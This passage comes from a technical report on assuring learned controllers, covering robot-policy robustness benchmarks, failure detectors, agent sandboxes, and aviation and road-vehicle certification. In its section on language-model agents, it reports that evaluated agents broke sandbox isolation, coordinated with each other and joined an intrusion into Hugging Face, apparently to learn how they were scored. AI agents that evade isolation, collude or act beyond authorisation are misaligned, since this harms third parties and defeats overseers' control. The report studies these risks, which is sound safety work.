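| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 87.0 | 94.9 |
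| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 87.5 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 88.1 | – |

Moving the camera or the robot's arm lowers success far more than other changes do. A newer model can be almost unaffected by noise and rewording and still fail nine times out of ten when the camera moves. ABot-M0 improves on this, with 80% success across all 10,030 altered versions and no extra training on them, but it still fails about a third of the time when the camera position changes. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so these results don't prove which kind of change is harder in general.

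A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a great deal when the main camera is moved or blacked out. After the main camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT in the table completed 59.7% of tasks, while a version without a wrist camera completed only 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera but kept the wrist view, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks.

The good results for reworded instructions are partly misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to reach for the original object. In training, each scene had apparently been enough to identify the task, so the model could succeed without learning to follow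 the instruction. Similarly, the CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always there. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also attributes scores above 90% largely to memorised responses.

In *MESA* (2026), policies built on a pretrained vision-language model followed instructions well, and better than policies trained from scratch. The policies generally performed worse with unfamiliar layouts and objects.

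The evidence from physical robots is more limited but points the same way. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tested two models on a humanoid robot, using scores that gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. Moving a table by 30 cm lowered the average score from about 87% to 73% for one model and from 70% to 40% for the other. An unfamiliar chair near the robot's path lowered both models' scores by about 27 points. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark for a real robot arm, tested ACT, a smaller imitation policy that doesn't use language. ACT's success rate was 18% on familiar setups and 8% on unfamiliar ones, though with five trials per task the difference could be due to chance.

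Most of these failures are probably harmless, since a robot that misses a bowl rarely hurts anyone. The tests measure whether the robot finishes its task, not whether it stays safe while failing. But they show that a 97% success rate guarantees little after a change the original tests didn't include.

### Failure detectors

Even if nobody can prove that a policy will work in a new scene, a monitor called a failure detector may catch its failures as it runs. The detector computes a score at every step that should rise when something is wrong, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors measure how unfamiliar the image is, and others measure how much the policy's successive plans disagree. SAFE, a 2025 detector for VLAs, uses the model's internal activations.

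Conformal prediction can set that threshold from the highest score in each of a set of successful runs. At the 95% level, a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm if it is exchangeable with the recorded runs.

This bounds false alarms but not misses. If failed runs have the same scores as successful ones, the detector will miss about 95% of them, even though the 5% bound on false alarms still holds. To bound misses, the engineer has to record failures too. If the engineer records 19 failed runs and sets the threshold at the lowest of their peak scores, a new failure of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of going undetected. That threshold may be so low that many successful runs set off the alarm. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of failure that weren't among the 19, which are often the ones the engineer most wants to catch.

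Even a good failure detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of runs fail, and the detector catches 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 runs it catches 9 of the 10 failures and raises about 50 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms are real. This is acceptable for a household robot that responds to an alarm by pausing to ask for help, but not for a car that responds by braking hard on a motorway.

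Moving the camera can also raise or lower every score, so the runs are no longer exchangeable and the 5% figure no longer applies. The detector therefore depends on the same stable conditions as the policy it monitors.

Detection also has to come early enough. Suppose the braking car's camera misses the obstacle, and the detector needs half a second of images before it raises the alarm. At 20 m/s the car covers 10 m in that time. If it started 42 m away, it has 32 m left, and under full braking it hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s. For the alarm to prevent the crash, the car must be at least 50 m away when the camera first misses the obstacle. If a robot arm has already let go of a glass, any alarm comes too late. An alarm can prevent harm only if a safe fallback exists from the system's state when the alarm is raised, which is the same condition that must be proved for a safety filter.

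### Language-model agents

Both obstacles are larger for language-model agents, which write text and computer commands instead of moving a robot. An agent's environment may be the whole internet, including people and other programs. Nobody has a plant model of such an environment, or a way to express "do nothing your operator hasn't authorised" as a set of states.

In practice, developers rely on run-time restrictions such as sandboxes, which limit the files and networks an agent can reach. Like safety filters, these restrictions don't depend on what the agent intends, but they protect only if the isolation is complete. It was incomplete in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. About 1,200 agents that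 were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers use safety cases when a complete proof isn't feasible. A safety case can include proofs about individual parts, such as a sandbox's access rules, but someone has to judge whether the whole argument is convincing.

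### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that tests of highly capable AI systems can't rule out rare or deliberately hidden failures, and that developers should therefore aim for quantitative guarantees built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. AI systems could draft the models and search for the proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small, trusted program can do the checking even if nobody trusts the system that wrote the proof.

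Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. For the threats that matter most, such as an engineered pathogen, an accurate model would need a very detailed account of human biology and measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. He doubts that AI will remove these difficulties soon enough to help. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the physical system to confirm that it still matches the proof's assumptions.

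Supporters reply that a crude over-approximation, like the one behind the water-tank shield, can be enough, so a model doesn't have to predict everything. They add that a guarantee can be a bound on probability instead of a certainty, and that writing the assumptions down lets others criticise them. Engineers already depend on such models for bridges and aircraft.

Which side is right depends on how the harm would occur. If it can occur only through a few measurable quantities, such as the gap to an obstacle or the concentration of a drug, a cautious model is feasible, and several of the proofs in earlier sections use one. If an AI system could cause harm by giving advice to a person, a cautious model would have to allow for anything the person might do with that advice. A verifier using such a model would reject almost every answer as potentially unsafe, which would make the system useless.

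ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, has backed the proposal with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The programme aims to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and to test them on well-defined tasks such as managing an electricity grid. Such tasks suit the approach because engineers already have equations for the grid and limits on its voltages and currents. Success on these tasks would be valuable, but it wouldn't answer Dickson's objection about pathogens.

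## How regulators and standards bodies assess learned controllers

Regulators have to decide whether a system may carry passengers even when nobody can prove that it is safe for its whole task. Aviation authorities have long based this decision partly on test results and partly on evidence of how engineers developed the software.

### Why trained weights don't fit aviation's software rules

Most airborne software follows DO-178C, a guideline that authorities accept as a way to meet their rules. Engineers write requirements for the system and refine them until they are detailed enough to program from. They then link every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. They must also examine how the software handles invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and equipment failures, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

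The amount of work depends on the development assurance level (DAL), which reflects the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit on such failures, per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Each condition within each decision, separately |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Every branch of the code |
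| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | No set share of the code |

Suppose a programmer writes the braking car's rule by hand: "if d is less than v²/10 + 0.1v, brake at 5 m/s²; otherwise follow the driver". Two tests, one on each side of the threshold, exercise both branches. If a reviewer finds a line that releases the brakes at exactly 13 m/s, the programmer must remove it because it doesn't correspond to any requirement.

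Suppose a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons makes the same decision. It has 4,417 weights and biases, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The code that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a single test can execute every statement in it. That test meets the level C target, even if nobody has checked what the network does at 13 m/s.

### EASA's proposals

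The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to replace line-by-line tracing with "learning assurance", which is evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model's performance on new data. It is writing the rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742.

EASA's first proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It responds to the EU's AI Act with general specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA also intends to initially limit how critical an AI function may be, and to bar safety-related systems from learning in service.

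The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September AVweb, an aviation news site, reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. The rules are therefore not yet binding.

On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which explores what later rules might require (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments until 12 August. This issue adds coverage of reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a system operates with little or no human intervention.

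The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) summarises the opening chapters. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, so it aims to bound the uncertainty. An applicant who can't trace an output to a rule has to show instead that it occurred within the declared operating domain, the conditions the system was built to handle.

This makes the description of the domain very important. For the braking car, the description "dry roads, up to 20 m/s" would leave out worn brakes and low sun. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which appeared before Issue 03, notes that EASA had given no further guidance on how to define such domains.

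The training data must be complete and representative of the domain. Recordings of an expert driver who never brakes harder than 2 m/s² would not meet this requirement for a car that may have to make emergency stops.

Applicants also have to show that the model generalises, which EASA called the main challenge, according to Aviation Today (2021). In Issue 02 of its concept paper, from 2024, EASA asked for a numerical bound on the gap between the model's performance in development and in operation. Such a bound usually covers only average performance.

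Issue 02 treated formal methods as one way to verify that a model is stable and robust, for example that a small change in its input can't cause a large change in its output. In 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried these methods on a neural network that predicts how long a mechanical bearing will last. Such single-step checks don't cover the closed loop, in which a controller's outputs affect its later inputs.

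The data requirement is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the agent generates its own training data. According to mefby, Issue 03 extends the requirement to training scenarios, which must be correct, complete and representative. For the braking car, an assessor would probably examine the simulator, the range of starting speeds and gaps, how often ice appears, and the size of the crash penalty.

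For advanced automation, EASA proposes that either a person supervise the system remotely and step in when alerted, or an independent oversight system replace the human supervisor. The second option resembles a safety filter. EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance level by one if an AI system makes operations safer overall, but never for catastrophic failures.

### The FAA and the joint industry standard

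In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and extend existing methods where possible. It has published less detailed technical guidance than EASA and relies more on industry standards.

The main document is a joint draft from two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA, describes a first issue limited to supervised learning with a frozen model, at level C or below. A second issue will cover reinforcement learning.

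The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. It also lists a report, due in June 2027, on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, so the second issue is probably years away.

The draft's scope depends on the training method. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, so a cloned policy could qualify if it met the other conditions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could not, even if it behaved identically. An engineer might try to get around this by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy the reinforcement-learned policy's actions. Assessors would then presumably ask why they should trust those actions as training data.

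### Certifying the filter instead of the policy

ASTM F3269, the run-time assurance standard built on the Simplex design, allows a complex function to meet a lower level of assurance than the one required for the hazard, as long as the monitor, switch and recovery functions that guard it meet the required level.

ARP4754, aviation's guideline for whole systems, allows a similar division. If a catastrophe would require two independent components to fail, engineers can develop one to level A and the other to a level as low as C. Engineers could therefore pair a learned policy at level C with a conventional filter at level A and stay within the draft standard's limit. This is probably the most realistic way for a learned controller to take on a critical role in aviation.

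The policy and the filter must be independent, so they can't rely on the same camera. The filter must also be simple enough to meet DO-178C.

### Two standards for road vehicles

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but sets no pass mark such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. The developer must also define indicators that show whether the argument's claims still hold once the vehicle is in service.

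ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, explains that it fits alongside two older standards, ISO 26262, which concerns whether a function works as specified, and ISO 21448, which concerns whether the specified function is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 states that nobody can give detailed process or product requirements for AI that would ensure an acceptably low risk, so it gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. BSI, the British standards body, has published an example for a network that recognises traffic signs.

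These arguments depend on the conditions in which the vehicle drives. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) recommends describing the place of deployment separately from the conditions the vehicle was designed for. A car designed for dry roads might be assigned a route with a shaded bend that stays icy until noon.

### A safety case for the braking car

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides engineers through the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

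1. Define the component's role, the hazards and the operating domain.
2. Turn the system's safety requirement into requirements on the component, and argue that they are sufficient.
3. Show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Record and justify how the model was designed and trained.
5. Verify the model against its requirements, using data its developers haven't seen or formal methods.
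6. Test the component within the whole system, and monitor the assumptions in use.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning as an iterative process called AMLAS-RL. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding.

For the braking car, suppose the top claim is "on the test track, the car hits the obstacle in fewer than one approach in 1,000". The brakes should deliver at least 4.5 m/s², and the measured gap should be within 3 m of the true one. At stage 2, the engineers require full braking whenever the measured gap is below v²/9 + 0.1v + 3, which is 49.4 m at 20 m/s. The argument then needs four supporting claims:

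| Claim | Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that obeys the braking rule never hits the obstacle, if brakes and sensor stay within their limits | Induction over control steps | Proof, given the plant model |
| The learned policy obeys the rule at every speed up to 20 m/s | Result from a network verifier | Proof, apart from rounding and verifier bugs |
| Brakes and sensor exceed their limits in fewer than 0.1% of approaches | 3,000 approaches, each ending in full braking, with both within limits throughout | Tests, at 95% confidence |
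| The track is dry, the obstacle is stationary and always detected, and each approach starts at least 50 m away at no more than 20 m/s | Track rules and daily inspection | Assumption |

The 0.1% in the top claim comes entirely from the tests. The team could have reached the same figure without any proof by running the policy through 3,000 approaches without a collision. The longer argument becomes worthwhile when the team retrains the policy, because the team can rerun the verifier and keep the brake and sensor records instead of repeating all the runs, provided that the new policy's driving doesn't make either record less accurate.

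On a frosty morning, the assumption that the track is dry fails, and none of the other evidence can make up for it. Someone therefore has to be responsible for closing the track, and a written argument makes the need for this harder to overlook.

Farrell and colleagues describe a similar combination for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes. Its engineers set out the safety argument as a diagram of claims and evidence, verified the network that interprets sonar images, and added monitors for use during the mission. Farrell and colleagues also describe a robot arm for collecting space debris, for which tests on physical hardware exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

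### What authorities have approved so far

Aviation authorities have probably not yet certified a learned controller for a function whose failure could cause an accident. The rules and the joint standard are still drafts, and the standard's first issue will exclude reinforcement learning and the two most critical levels. An authority can approve a new kind of design before these are final through "special conditions", extra requirements that it writes for a particular case. EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects in this way, but those papers concern systems that support pilots and air traffic controllers. Many details of certification projects are confidential, so an authority may have approved a learned controller without attracting much attention.

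Neither the experimental X-62A flights nor the prototype ACAS Xu networks count as a precedent.

Cars with learned components already drive passengers without anyone at the wheel, but their approvals don't establish that they are safe from every starting state. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which include no test of a driving policy. California also requires permits for driverless services, and Waymo holds them. An applicant must describe the operating domain, report its test results and certify that the vehicle can handle that domain. The best evidence that Waymo's cars are safe is their crash record, most of which the company collected after it received the permits.

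In much of the rest of the world, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before sale. In December 2021 Germany's motor transport authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The authority applied UN Regulation No. 157, which requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety process and tests on a track and on public roads. The regulation is the same whether a neural network or a hand-written program controls the car. Mercedes-Benz hasn't published enough detail to show how much of the driving is learned, so this approval provides little information about learned policies in particular.

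### Is good process evidence of safety?

Critics object that a developer can follow every step of a standard and still produce a dangerous system. DO-178C states that meeting a software level does not imply any particular failure rate, so following the level A process cannot prove a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger and left about 40% of the identified hazards open. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with over 30 years of service must be safe.

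Tracing code to requirements also can't reveal that the requirements are wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements let it push the nose down repeatedly on the reading of a single faulty sensor.

Defenders reply that regulators have no complete alternative. Tests can't confirm the failure rates that aviation demands, and a proof depends on assumptions that people have to check and maintain. A good process makes someone responsible for each assumption. It also seems to work, since airliner accidents caused by software that departed from its requirements are extremely rare. After the Nimrod review, the obvious remedy was to have independent people look for flaws in the safety argument, and UL 4600 requires an independent assessment for the same reason.

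This reply is strong for conventional software, where decades of flights provide evidence linking the development process to its results. Learned controllers have no such record, and ISO/PAS 8800 acknowledges that nobody yet knows which process would ensure a low risk. Limiting them to level C is therefore sensible, because it lets evidence accumulate where a failure is unlikely to be fatal. If a hundred aircraft each flew 3,000 hours in a year without a failure, that record could support a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour.
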